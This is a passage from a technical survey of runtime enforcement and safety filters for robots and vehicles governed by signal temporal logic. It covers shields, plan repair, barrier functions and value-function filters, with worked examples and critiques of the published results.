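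Su and colleagues mention that an enforcer could check the important moments slightly early. A final check at 8.9 seconds would leave enough time to stop from any speed up to 30. But choosing how early to check requires a model of the brakes, which the engineer would have to supply separately. The early check would also interfere with a vehicle that would have stopped by itself at 9.5 seconds.

Editing values makes more sense for quantities that electronics can set almost immediately. The charging rule may be such a case, since a charger can usually limit its current very quickly. The rule requires the current to stay below 10 between 2 and 10 seconds unless the voltage has already reached 4.2 volts. For vehicle speed, the paper reports corrected signals and computing times, but it doesn't report a real or simulated vehicle following the corrections.

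### Correcting a controller's outputs

In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues place an enforcer, called a shield, directly after the controller. The shield receives the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a faulty output within the same clock cycle. A program builds the shield by solving a game between two players. The first chooses the inputs and the faulty outputs, and the second chooses the corrections and loses if the corrected output ever breaks the rule. A strategy with which the second player never loses becomes the shield. Because the first player may make any mistake, the shield works for any controller. Other researchers have applied shields to human operators.

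Earlier shields handled only true-or-false signals, so they could require impossible values when the signals stood for measurements. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' rules requires the size of the error in a car engine's mixture of air and fuel to be below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 after a change to another. A true-or-false shield may require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which no number satisfies. Wu and colleagues' method finds such contradictions at design time and excludes them from the game. Su and colleagues' enforcer has no such check, so its result depends on the optimisation having a solution.

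To choose a value, the shield first predicts the next one from recent values and accepts the prediction if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise, a solver finds the permitted value closest to the recent average. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the error, which has been about 0.05, jumps to 0.5. Minimal modification would return a value just under 0.2, whereas the shield would return something near 0.05. The shield makes a larger change, but its output looks more like a real engine's.

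The shield smooths its corrected signal but has no model of the machine, so it will make a sudden jump if the rule requires one. Wu and colleagues say that they do not aim to correct the flawed system. In the engine example, the shield protects other components that read the error signal, while the mixture in the engine may remain wrong. For 13 sets of rules from seven applications, the shield computed each correction in less than 0.5 milliseconds. It can handle some nested rules, which Su and colleagues' method cannot, but it is limited to safety rules, meaning rules for which a finite trace is enough to prove a violation.

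### Repairing the plan

An enforcer can gain time by acting on the vehicle's planned motion. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks the planned trajectory of Apollo, an open-source driving system, before the trajectory reaches the module that produces steering and braking commands. It combines the plan with Apollo's predictions about other road users and traffic lights, then computes the robustness of traffic laws written in a language based on STL.

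If the robustness falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan where this happens. It calculates how strongly each variable affects the robustness there, using smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. It then changes the controllable variable with the strongest effect and reduces the change if the robustness gets worse.

In one example, a car approaches a light that will turn red. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the stop line after 6 seconds, which gives a robustness of 6.15, below the threshold of 10. REDriver moves that planned position back by 7.7 metres and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The car would now have to cover 3.3 metres between seconds 4 and 6, averaging 1.7 metres per second, and 16.6 metres between seconds 6 and 8, averaging 8.3. But the plan still lists speeds of 5.4, 5.1 and 3.9 metres per second at seconds 4, 6 and 8.

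Sun and colleagues acknowledge that REDriver ignores such connections between variables. Accounting for them would require a full physical model and amount to rebuilding the planner. An inconsistent plan matters less than an inconsistent final command would, because Apollo's control module still has to turn the plan into steering and braking, and Apollo soon replaces the plan. But the car may not follow the repaired plan, so repairing the plan cannot guarantee that the car obeys the law.

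Their definition of the problem does not require soundness either. They aim to maximise the gain in robustness divided by the size of the change, and they count a law as enforced if the car obeys it in more than half of the runs. They ran Apollo 7.0 in a simulator 100 times for each setting, in three situations chosen because Apollo tends to break the traffic-light law in them.

| Situation | Apollo alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
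|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The gain at the T-junction was small because heavy traffic often made Apollo issue a stop command, which overrides the plan. At thresholds of 1.0 and above, REDriver began to repair plans that were already lawful. The best thresholds come from the runs that produced the scores, so performance in new situations could be lower. Checks averaged less than 2.5 milliseconds and never took more than 12. The method assumes that the sensor data are accurate.

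### Enforcement with a model of the motion

Sarwar and colleagues write the rule as a hybrid automaton, a set of driving modes that each have their own equations of motion and limits. The enforcer uses these equations to calculate when the vehicle will reach a limit. It can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one, even between two of the controller's commands.

In one example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, but the following car's faulty controller keeps accelerating. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, inserts a command to hold the speed at 5.22 seconds, and suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds. At 10.67 seconds, with the gap at 70 metres, it inserts a command to slow down. The enforcer's average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per event.

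The theorem requires that every permitted state have some command leading to another permitted state. This leaves much of the work to the engineer, who has to set each mode's limits so that enough braking distance always remains. The calculations are also exact only for certain classes of hybrid automata.

The method in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) switches to a backup controller instead of editing commands. It starts from a region, defined by both the robot's state and the monitor's stage, in which the backup can obey the rule for ever. The main controller may leave this region if it first supplies a sequence of future commands that leads back to it.

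At each step, the program calculates every state that those commands could produce under bounded disturbances such as drag. If all of them end inside the region, it applies the first command and stores the rest. If not, it runs the commands it stored at the previous step and then hands control to the backup.

The test used a one-tenth-scale car with a human driver. The car had to be travelling faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a "clock tower" 2.54 metres from the start, as in *Back to the Future*. The backup braked, and it could stop the car in time only below a certain speed, which fell from 1.66 metres per second at the start to zero near the tower. To pass the tower fast enough, the car had to exceed that speed and so could no longer stop in time. When the driver then gave unsafe commands, the program used the stored ones instead, and the car passed the tower fast enough to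 satisfy the rule, which braking would have broken.

Abate and colleagues delayed the human driver's commands by 250 milliseconds to obtain a sequence of future commands. At 2 metres per second, the car travels half a metre in that time.

Their rules are in LTL, and they exclude those that require something to happen eventually, because guaranteeing such a rule essentially means designing a controller for the task. Their own formula, "not at the tower until at the tower and fast", does not quite meet this restriction, because the usual "until" requires the car to reach the tower at some point. A backup that stops the car forever before the tower satisfies only the weaker rule that the car must not pass slowly. An STL deadline would turn "eventually" into a safety rule, but the backup would still have to be able to complete the task in time.

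| Method | What it changes | What it needs to know about the robot | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Signal values | Nothing about its motion | The edited signal |
| Wu and colleagues | Controller outputs | Recent outputs and which values can occur together | The edited outputs |
| Sun and colleagues | Planned trajectory | The plan, the map and predictions of the surroundings | Pass rates in simulation |
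| Sarwar and colleagues | Choice and timing of commands | Equations of motion for each mode | Motion that follows the equations |
| Abate and colleagues | Which controller is in charge | Dynamics, disturbance bounds, the backup's safe region and upcoming commands | Motion within the disturbance bounds |

A guarantee about the vehicle's motion also reduces transparency somewhat. Abate and colleagues' program overestimates the set of states the vehicle could reach, so it sometimes rejects safe commands. In its basic form, it also never returns control to the driver after a rejection, although Abate and colleagues note that it could do so once the vehicle is back in the safe region. Optimisation-based command filters need similar knowledge of the robot but can leave the driver in control.

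## Filtering commands so that the rule can always still be met

Baird and Coogan's filter, published in 2023, searches at every step for a sequence of future commands that satisfies the rule and starts as close as possible to the driver's nominal command. The robot executes only the first command in the sequence, and the filter plans again at the next step. The driver's command passes unchanged whenever the filter can find a plan that begins with it.

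### A window over the past and the future

The rule φ must hold at every step of the run, and its horizon must be finite, say h steps. At time t, a plan consists of N commands, and a model of the robot turns them into predicted states up to time t + N. The plan must meet three conditions:

- Every predicted state follows from the one before it under a permitted command.
- φ holds at every time from t − h to t + N − b.
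- The last b predicted states belong to a persistently safe set S.

Among all such plans, the program picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the nominal command. The objective does not include the later commands.

The window reaches into the past because old obligations may still be open. If the robot left its permitted range two steps ago, a plan that applied the rule only from now on could miss the deadline for returning. The program can drop times before t − h because every reading that matters for them has already arrived.

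The persistently safe set keeps a plan from ending in a state from which a violation is inevitable. S contains runs of b states from which a known strategy keeps the rule for ever. The simplest case has b = 1 and uses a control invariant set, in which every state has a permitted command leading to another state in the set. If φ holds for any trace that never leaves a region Ω, then every control invariant set inside Ω is persistently safe. To find the largest one, engineers start with Ω₀ = Ω and repeat

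Ωₖ₊₁ = Pre(Ωₖ) ∩ Ωₖ

until the set stops changing. Pre is the one-step set from the feasible-set calculation, and each round removes the states from which every command leads outside.

Longer runs suit robots that cannot stop. For example, a drone that cannot hover and must pass a beacon once a minute can stay safe by repeating a suitable lap. Baird and Coogan's definition covers such sets, but they give a method only for b = 1.

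### Why a plan now means a plan next time

Suppose the program has found a plan at time t and the robot has executed its first command. At t + 1, the robot can still use the remaining N − 1 commands, and the strategy for S supplies one more. The old part of the plan still satisfies the rule, and the new final state is still in S. So at least one plan exists at t + 1, although the program may find one closer to the new nominal command. By the same argument, if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

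The argument works only if the strategy keeps the robot in S, but Baird and Coogan's definition requires only that the strategy satisfy φ. For example, suppose a machine alternates between positions 0 and 1 whatever the command, and the rule allows both. The set containing only 0 fits the definition. But if the current plan ends at 0, the plan made one step later must end at 1, which is outside the set, so the program would have no solution. Adding 1 to the set solves the problem. Control invariant sets avoid it, and the published example uses one.

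### A cart that may leave its range for a short time

The example is a cart with position p and speed v. With steps of one second, its model is

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

where the command u lies between −1 and 1. The cart should stay between 0.9 and 1.1. It may leave that range if, within two seconds, it begins a stay inside it that lasts at least two seconds:

(p in range) or eventually[0,2] always[0,2] (p in range)

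At one reading per second, such a stay covers three consecutive readings. The horizon is four steps, and Baird and Coogan set N = 4 and b = 1. The cart is in S if p and p + v are both in range, because it can then stop with the command −v.

The cart starts at rest at 1.1, and the nominal command is always 1.

| Second | Position | Speed | Filtered command | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | The cart can still return by second 4 |
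| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | −1 | Weaker braking would make it late |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0 | −1 | Anything else would make it late |
| 3 | 2.1 | −1 | 1 | The nominal command stops the cart in range |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | The cart must still be in range at second 6 |

After the first command, the cart's speed is 1, so it will be at 2.1 at second 2 whatever happens. It must therefore begin its stay by second 4, when its position will be

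p(4) = 2.1 + v(2) + v(3) = 4.1 + 2u(1) + u(2)

The smallest possible value is 1.1, which requires both commands to be −1. Since 1.1 is also the upper limit of the range, no other pair of commands works.

At second 3, the cart is on its way to 1.1, and its position at second 5 will be 0.1 + u(3). Any command from 0.8 to 1 keeps that position in range, so the nominal command of 1 passes. At second 4, the only position in the stay not yet fixed is p(6) = 1.1 + u(4). The command must lie between −0.2 and 0, so the filter chooses 0, the value closest to the nominal command. At second 5, the cart is again at rest at 1.1 with its stay assured, and the cycle repeats. Over one cycle, the commands are 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, and the positions are 1.1, 1.1, 2.1, 2.1, 1.1.

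The filter makes the smallest possible change at each step, but passing the command at second 0 leads to full braking for the next two seconds. Over each cycle, the filter's changes total 5, the same as if it held the cart still by sending the command 0 five times. The sum of squared changes, which gives larger changes more weight, is 9 for the filter and 5 for standing still. Minimizing changes to later commands as well could make the motion smoother, but the program would then need a forecast of the driver's commands.

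The plan also has no room for error. If the speed at second 1 is 1.01 instead of 1, full braking brings the cart only to 1.13 by second 4. The program then has no solution, and the published algorithm has no fallback for that case.

The model itself contains a much larger error. In the model, the cart moves at its old speed for the whole second, but a real cart accelerating steadily would be at 1.6 after one second. Under the same commands, a real cart would be outside the range at seconds 1, 2 and 3 and would begin its stay at second 4, one second late. Shorter steps reduce this error, and Baird and Coogan also ran the example with steps of a quarter of a second.

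Another experiment tested a rule about the unlimited past. If the cart was at 1.3 or beyond at any time two or more seconds ago, it must now stay at or below 1.3. The program needs to store only whether that has happened. When the nominal command varied as a slow wave, the filter let most commands through, and the cart exceeded 1.3 once, for less than two seconds.

### Computing a plan in time

The planning problem is a mixed-integer convex programme, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables represent the choices in the formula. For the upper limit of the range, the program can write

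p ≤ 1.1 + M(1 − z)

where M is a large number. If z = 1, the limit applies, and if z = 0, it has no effect. An "eventually" over three readings needs one such variable for each reading, and at least one of them must be 1. Baird and Coogan use an encoding in which "and" adds no such variables and the number for "or" grows only logarithmically.

Each additional variable can double the number of combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Solvers usually rule out most combinations early, but an engineer cannot count on that for a new rule.

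With one-second steps, planning on a 2022 laptop took 0.0099 seconds per step for the constant command and 0.011 seconds for the wave. With quarter-second steps, it took 0.043 and 0.049 seconds. The four-second horizon is then 16 steps. Baird and Coogan give it as 8 at one point, but that is the length of each two-second part.

These times are short enough for the example, but the example has only two state variables, one command and a simple rule. At ten steps a second, the horizon would be 40 steps. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of steps, planning would take about 0.11 seconds, longer than the 0.1-second step. Baird and Coogan also report only one computing time per setting and no worst case.

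### Is the filter sound and complete?

Baird and Coogan conclude that their method is sound (it never accepts a plan that breaks the rule) and complete (it finds a plan that meets the rule whenever one exists). But the result they cite is about translating an STL formula into a mixed-integer programme. The filter also requires the plan to end in S after N steps, which can exclude safe commands.

In the cart example, the size of the first command depends on N. With N = 4, it can be 1. With N = 3, the cart has to be back in S a second earlier, so the first command can be at most 0.5. With N = 2, it can be at most 0, so the cart never leaves its range even though the rule allows it to. N = 4 excludes no permitted trips, because they all return to S in time. The claim of completeness therefore holds for the one-second example but not for the method in general.

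The filter could restrict a patrolling robot more. Suppose the robot must visit its dock at least once a minute, S consists of standing at the dock, and N covers ten seconds. The filter would keep the robot within ten seconds' travel of the dock, although the rule allows almost thirty. Baird and Coogan point out that a larger N gives the filter more freedom, but it also makes the planning problem larger.

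The safety theorem covers nonlinear dynamics, but the planning problem takes its solvable form only if the dynamics are linear. A robot that steers has nonlinear dynamics, because its motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. Baird and Coogan assume that the functions in the predicates are convex, but conditions of the form f(x) ≥ c fit a convex programme only if f is concave. The cart's functions meet both requirements because they are linear, and linear functions are both convex and concave.

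The rule "Stay at least half a metre from the person" is not linear once the robot can move around the person. An engineer can replace the circle around the person with a square and require the robot to be to the left of the square, to the right, in front or behind. This adds a four-way "or" at every predicted step.

The proof also assumes no disturbances. Baird and Coogan leave bounded uncertainty to future work, so engineers would have to tighten the rule for a real robot.

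### Barrier functions: a region that shrinks on schedule

A control barrier function replaces the plan with an inequality on the present command. The function b(x, t) is positive inside a permitted region and zero at its edge. The command must satisfy

rate of change of b ≥ −α(b)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, b may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there. For dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the inequality is linear in u. Finding the best command is then a quadratic programme with no 0-or-1 variables.

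Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, let the region change over time so that it enforces a deadline. In one example, a robot starts at (0, 0) and must come within 5 units of the point (10, 0) at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. The barrier function is

b(x, t) = 10 − t/3 − (distance to the point)

This describes a disc that shrinks from a radius of 10 at the start, when the robot is on its edge, to a radius of 5 at second 15. If the robot stays inside the disc, it meets the deadline. With α(b) = b², it must approach the point at a speed of at least 1/3 − b². This minimum is a third of a unit per second at the edge and falls to 0.08 when the robot is half a unit inside the edge. From about 0.58 units inside, the robot need not approach at all.

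The rule itself allows the robot to wait until second 10 before setting off if its top speed is 1. With a disc of radius 20 − t, the robot could wait for about nine seconds but would then have to move at nearly full speed. Every barrier function thus imposes a schedule that the rule does not require, so a filter built on it may override commands that the rule would allow.

To combine two conditions with margins b₁ and b₂, Lindemann and Dimarogonas use −ln(e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂)), a smooth function that is always below the smaller margin. If both margins are 0.5, it gives −0.19, so the combined barrier excludes a state that satisfies both conditions. They switch off each barrier when its time interval ends, because otherwise a robot could never leave one target for the next.

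In their simulation, five robots that could drive in any direction carried out a 90-second set of shared tasks. The state had 15 numbers, and choosing a command took 5 milliseconds on average on a two-core 1.8 GHz processor. The cart's filter was slower, even though it ran on newer hardware and its state had only two numbers. The tasks differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but the barrier method avoids most of the computation because the designer has already chosen the schedule.

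The theorem assumes that commands have no upper limit and can move every part of the state in any direction at once. The cart meets neither condition, since its command is limited and affects its position only through its speed. A robot that met both conditions would have no stopping distance, but stopping distance is the main reason a mobile robot needs a filter.

The fragment of STL that Lindemann and Dimarogonas use has no "or" and no nested timed operators, so it excludes the cart's rule and the slow-down rule. The method can also fail on some simple tasks that the fragment allows. If an obstacle lies between a robot and its target, the barrier for reaching the target and the barrier for avoiding the obstacle can push in exactly opposite directions, and the quadratic programme may then have no solution. In the simulation, a repulsion term in the robots' dynamics kept them from colliding,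 so the STL formula did not have to require collision avoidance.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) accounts for limits on the commands and covers more of the language. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) adds "or" by allowing barriers with sharp corners.

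*Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers rules about reaching one place by a deadline while avoiding others. While the robot runs, the program simulates a backup strategy over a short horizon. This simulation defines the safe set implicitly, so the program does not compute the set in advance.

### Nested rules and several barriers at once

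Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, build barriers for nested rules from reachable sets. One of their tasks requires a robot with a top speed of 1 to satisfy

eventually[0,15] always[2,10] (within 1 unit of a point)

The calculation starts with the innermost condition. The stay begins two seconds after the moment that satisfies "eventually", so the robot must be within 3 units of the point at that moment. It has up to 15 seconds to get that close, so it must start within 18 units. One barrier shrinks the disc's radius from 18 units to 3 by second 15. Another shrinks it to 1 unit by second 17 and keeps it there until second 25. If the robot comes within 3 units at second 6, the program shifts the later schedule earlier, so that the stay runs from second 8 to second 16.

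The sets also show which tasks are achievable. The robot can satisfy the full rule by making this stay or by completing a different task, which is possible only if it starts within 19 units of a second point. A robot that started 16 units from the first point and 24.5 from the second completed the stay. When the software chose the second task instead, the quadratic programme became infeasible.

The method can handle "or" only at the outermost level of a formula, so Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas rewrite "always (A or B)" as "(always A) or (always B)". They acknowledge that this is stricter. For some safety rules, it defeats the purpose. The slow-down rule becomes "either nobody ever comes near, or the robot always responds as though somebody were near". The cart's rule becomes "either always in range, or always about to begin a two-second stay". Under the second option, a new stay must begin by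 the time the last one ends, so the cart could never leave its range again.

Unlike Baird and Coogan's, their guarantee also requires the quadratic programme to have a solution at every moment, but several individually valid barriers can together leave no permitted command. For control-affine dynamics, a solution is certain if the barriers are active at different times. Otherwise, the paper suggests checking in advance whether the barriers are compatible, designing them for weaker motors than the robot has, or choosing a steeper α. In simulation, every robot that started in a suitable place with a suitably chosen task obeyed its rules and command limits.

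In its original form, the barrier method chooses the smallest command that works, which makes it a controller. An engineer can turn it into a filter by minimizing the command's distance from the nominal command instead of its size. Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas describe this option and use it in their simulations.

### Filtering with a value function

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) defines the value V of a history as the highest robustness that any future commands can achieve. Q is the highest robustness still possible if the robot first executes a particular command. The paper counts a robustness of zero as satisfying the rule, so a command leaves the rule achievable exactly when its Q is at least 0. The paper's filter passes every such command and replaces any other with the one that has the highest Q.

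This filter is called least restrictive because it intervenes only when the nominal command would make the rule impossible to satisfy. It needs no terminal set or fixed schedule. When it does intervene, it can change the command a lot. For example, when the corridor robot is moving at 1 metre per second, 0.6 metres from its stop line, and the driver commands full acceleration, Q is −0.11 for accelerating, 0 for holding the speed and 0.1 for full braking, so the filter brakes fully.

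This is a switch with an optimal backup. A designer could instead send the command closest to the nominal one among those with Q of at least 0. Here, that command is to hold the speed. The proof would still work, because it requires only that the value never become negative.

A filter can keep a rule achievable without the rule ever being satisfied. In an example from So and colleagues, a machine has two states, 0 and 1, and each command selects the next state. The rule is to reach state 1 eventually. The machine can always do this on the next step, so Q never falls below 0 and the filter never intervenes, even if the driver selects 0 forever. If the rule has a deadline, selecting 0 at the last opportunity makes Q negative, and the filter intervenes. So and colleagues' guarantee covers formulas in which every "until", and therefore every "eventually", has a time limit.

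The main demonstration falls outside that guarantee. Two agents on a grid must reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect their gear before entering, and keep returning for wood and a saw. They must also avoid walls and stay exactly two cells apart. Only the first task has a deadline, so two agents that stood idle at the worksite could keep the value at or above 0 and never fetch wood again.

When one agent was trying to get coffee or tea, the filter still led the pair through the required tasks, while a filter that covered only the walls and spacing left them deadlocked. In a test of a shorter version of the rule by So and colleagues on a small Crazyflie drone, only the run with the full filter succeeded. These runs show that the filter can correct careless commands, but they don't prove that it always will.

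Looking up Q is quick, and most of the computation happens before the robot starts. The method of So and colleagues splits a formula into parts and begins with the last. For "hold the cup until the handover, then retreat", a program would first compute how well the robot can retreat from each state, then use those values as the target for the "until". V is defined for any formula, but their method covers only some. It accepts many chains of "until" and conditions that must recur for ever, but it allows little nesting inside "always". For example, they report that they cannot convert "always (A or eventually (B and eventually C))".

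Like computing the feasible sets, the exact calculation has to cover every state. A deadline adds a countdown timer to the state, so a limit of 60 steps makes the table 61 times as large. The grid example has four position numbers, and the drone's controller followed waypoints at the centres of grid cells. For states with many more dimensions, So and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, which can approximate the values.

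Approximating Q weakens the guarantee. If a learned Q is 0.15 too high for the corridor robot, full acceleration appears to have a value of 0.04, so it passes the filter, and after that the robot can no longer stop before the line. Requiring a Q of at least 0.15 would prevent this, but only if the engineer knows the error never exceeds 0.15.

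## Rules over human commands

A filter's safety proof covers every command a driver could give, so it holds whether the driver is a person or a neural network. But the filter has to be designed differently for a person, because a person reacts to it. Suppose a driver asks the corridor robot for gentle acceleration, the filter refuses because somebody is in the way, and the driver pushes the stick fully forward. Once the path is clear, the filter passes the new command, and the robot accelerates much harder than the driver first wanted. A human driver may also have a good reason to break a rule, such as a danger the robot's sensors have missed.

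### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

In autumn 2014, F-16 fighters received the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It does not use STL; its rule, "do not hit the ground", defines a forbidden region and needs no timed operators.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice gave an altitude warning and then a pull-up command, while the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At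 the dive's average rate, a fall of 3,000 feet would take little more than three seconds.

Warnings could not have saved this unconscious pilot, so the case strongly supports giving a program authority to act, but the pilot also could not disagree with the program. For conscious operators, Hobbs and colleagues say a designer must also settle how much risk is acceptable in different circumstances, whether the operator can turn the system off, how well the operator can understand it, and how to handle false alarms and missed dangers.

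These choices affect each other. A pilot who flies low on purpose needs the system to wait until the last safe moment, because every unnecessary pull-up spoils the manoeuvre and gives the pilot a reason to switch the system off. The pilot then has full control but no protection if they later lose consciousness.

### Removing unsafe options in advance

The shields described earlier correct an output after the controller has produced it. For a human operator, a designer can instead use a preemptive shield, which removes the unsafe actions from the list of options at each step before the operator chooses. The operator can pick any remaining action, so the shield never has to overrule a choice.

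A simulated surveillance drone shows how this works. The operator picks the drone's next waypoint from a list, under rules that include these:

- The drone may fly only to a directly connected waypoint.
- It must leave a restricted zone within two steps.
- Once its battery is low, it must reach a landing site within ten steps.

Suppose the drone has already spent two steps in the restricted zone. Four waypoints are available, two of them inside the zone. The shield disables those two, and the operator chooses between the other two.

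The screen also shows why an option is forbidden. A program looks for the smallest set of rules that is enough to make the option unsafe, which here is the zone rule alone. It can then show how the forbidden choice could lead to a point where a violation is unavoidable. This is most useful when several deadlines interact. For example, a waypoint may look harmless but leave the drone too far from the landing site to arrive in time without crossing the restricted zone.

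For the rule combinations tested, computing the shield and its explanations took up to about 12 seconds, all before the mission. The demonstration measured computing time and showed the interface working, but it did not test whether operators make fewer mistakes or accept the explanations. The method is better suited to operators who pick waypoints than to those who use a joystick, because joystick users give many commands a second and have no time to read a list.

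### Advice that takes the controls

The advisory controller in *Advisory Temporal Logic Inference and Controller Design for Semiautonomous Robots* (Xu, Saha and colleagues, 2018) drives the robot whenever the controller is on, although its name suggests that it leaves the person's commands unchanged.

Each piece of advice consists of two STL formulas. A selection formula describes the surroundings in which the advice applies, and a motion formula describes how the robot should then move. For example, if a moving obstacle starts on one side of the room, the robot should pass through a certain region during a certain time interval before heading for its goal. A program learns both formulas from recordings of successful and failed attempts. It divides the recordings with a decision tree until the formulas separate most successes from failures. Xu and colleagues chose temporal logic partly because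 people can read the formulas.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-armed robot mounted on a powered wheelchair, designed to help people with limited mobility. The operator controlled the robot with a keyboard and had 24 seconds to make it grasp a bottle on a shelf while avoiding two moving obstacles. The program learned from 30 attempts by one demonstrator, 19 of which succeeded. The researchers then collected 30 new attempts with the advisory controller. They also tested the method on two real quadrotors.

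When the controller is on, it computes the commands that satisfy the motion formula with the least effort. In the wheelchair game, it moves the base and holds the arm still, so an operator who is reaching for the bottle when it takes over also loses control of the arm. The operator can normally switch the controller on or off, but the controller switches itself on if the operator's current command is about to break a safety rule.

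It also switches itself off if no sequence of commands can satisfy the motion formula, which can combine safety rules with waypoints that the robot must reach in time. A robot that is too late for its waypoint could therefore lose its protection against an obstacle it could still avoid. A safer design would drop the waypoint first and return control only if the safety rules alone could not be satisfied.

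Another problem with the published algorithm is that it sets a safety alert when danger approaches but never clears it. If the operator later switched the controller off, the old alert would switch it back on in the same step, as long as the controller could still find a plan. The omission is probably a mistake in the listing, but it would prevent the operator from switching the controller off for the rest of the run.

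In the wheelchair test, the controller stayed on until it switched itself off or the operator had to take over to grasp the bottle. This is a reasonable way to test the quality of the advice, but it cannot show when people would choose to accept the help or how they would react to an unexpected takeover.

### Turning uncertainty about a person into a margin

Predicting what a person is about to do would let a controller intervene earlier and more gently. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach using STL with Uncertainty (STL-U), a version of STL for predictions given as ranges.

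A neural network predicts the signals 30 times from the same recent data, with a different random selection of its internal connections switched off each time. At each future instant, the spread of the 30 predictions gives a range that should contain the true value with 95% confidence. The network does not predict the person's commands separately. If people have behaved differently in similar situations, the ranges should be wide.

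The monitor then computes robustness with intervals, much as Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor does for readings that have not yet arrived. The difference is that the ends of each interval come from the network's uncertainty instead of fixed limits on the signal. Dong and colleagues give an example from diabetes care, where blood glucose must always stay above 70 milligrams per decilitre:

| Predicted glucose | Margin above 70 |
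|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | −10 to 10 |
| 40 to 65 | −30 to −5 |
| Both instants, joined by "always" | −30 to −5 |

Even the best case breaks the rule by 5, so the controller should act. When an interval contains zero, a cautious controller uses the lower end.

As with conformal prediction, the 95% applies to each prediction separately, so a positive lower end does not mean the person will keep the rule with 95% probability.

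In the driving experiment, a simulated car followed another along a straight road. The rule required its acceleration to always stay between −6 and 6 metres per second squared, which prevents harsh braking and sudden bursts of speed. The network used the last 3 seconds to predict the next 2. Programs with a cautious or aggressive driving style stood in for human drivers.

The controller adjusts the driver's pedals according to ρ, the lower end of the robustness interval. At normal speeds, it always limits the brake and the throttle to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is full force. If ρ is above −3, it does nothing more. If ρ is −3 or lower because of predicted hard braking, it releases the throttle and sets the brake to

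(1 + 1/|ρ − 3|) × the average brake over the last five steps,

again with a limit of 0.6. Suppose the worst predicted deceleration is 10 metres per second squared and the recent average brake is 0.35. Then ρ is −4, the factor is 8/7, and the new brake setting is 0.40. The car begins to slow gently now, so that it need not brake hard later. A more severe prediction produces a smaller increase, because the formula aims for smoothness.

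| | Cautious driver | Aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning time, using only the mean prediction | 0.13 s | 0.45 s |
| Average warning time, using STL-U | 1.70 s | 1.50 s |
| Average number of hazards, original controller | 4.88 | 4.18 |
| Average number of hazards, adapted controller | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average distance to the car ahead, original controller | 14.5 m | 12.6 m |
| Average distance to the car ahead, adapted controller | 20.0 m | 20.3 m |

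Average speed fell by only 1% for the cautious driver and 7% for the aggressive one. The number of hazards, defined as accelerations beyond the limits, fell by almost 90%. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the predictions, because a permanent cap on both pedals also makes such accelerations less likely, and the comparison did not include a controller with the caps alone.

The diabetes experiment used a more graded response. If the lower end of the predicted glucose interval was below 50, the controller stopped the patient's background insulin. Between 50 and 70, it gave 80% of the usual dose, and for predictions above the upper limit of 180, it gave 120% or 150%. Over seven simulated days, the share of time virtual patients spent in the safe range rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. Dangerous episodes became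 less frequent in all three groups, but the drop was statistically significant only for adults.

The driving controller would be dangerous in an emergency. If a child ran into the road, the driver would need full braking, but the controller would allow only 60%. Below a set minimum speed, the published algorithm releases the brake entirely to keep the car from going too slowly. These choices may suit smooth driving on an open road, but a rule written for comfort can then override a driver who is trying to prevent a collision.

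### A learned filter for spills

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as predicates. For example, no sensor measures how close sweets are to falling out of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter, built without STL, that stops a robot arm from spilling them.

Their filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after a command. The model works in a latent space, a compressed numerical description of the camera images. The researchers trained it on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm picked up the bag and spilled sweets, and labelled the images that showed a failure by hand. A classifier learned from these labels to recognise a spill in the latent space. Another network learned to output a value that estimates whether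 the robot can still avoid a spill.

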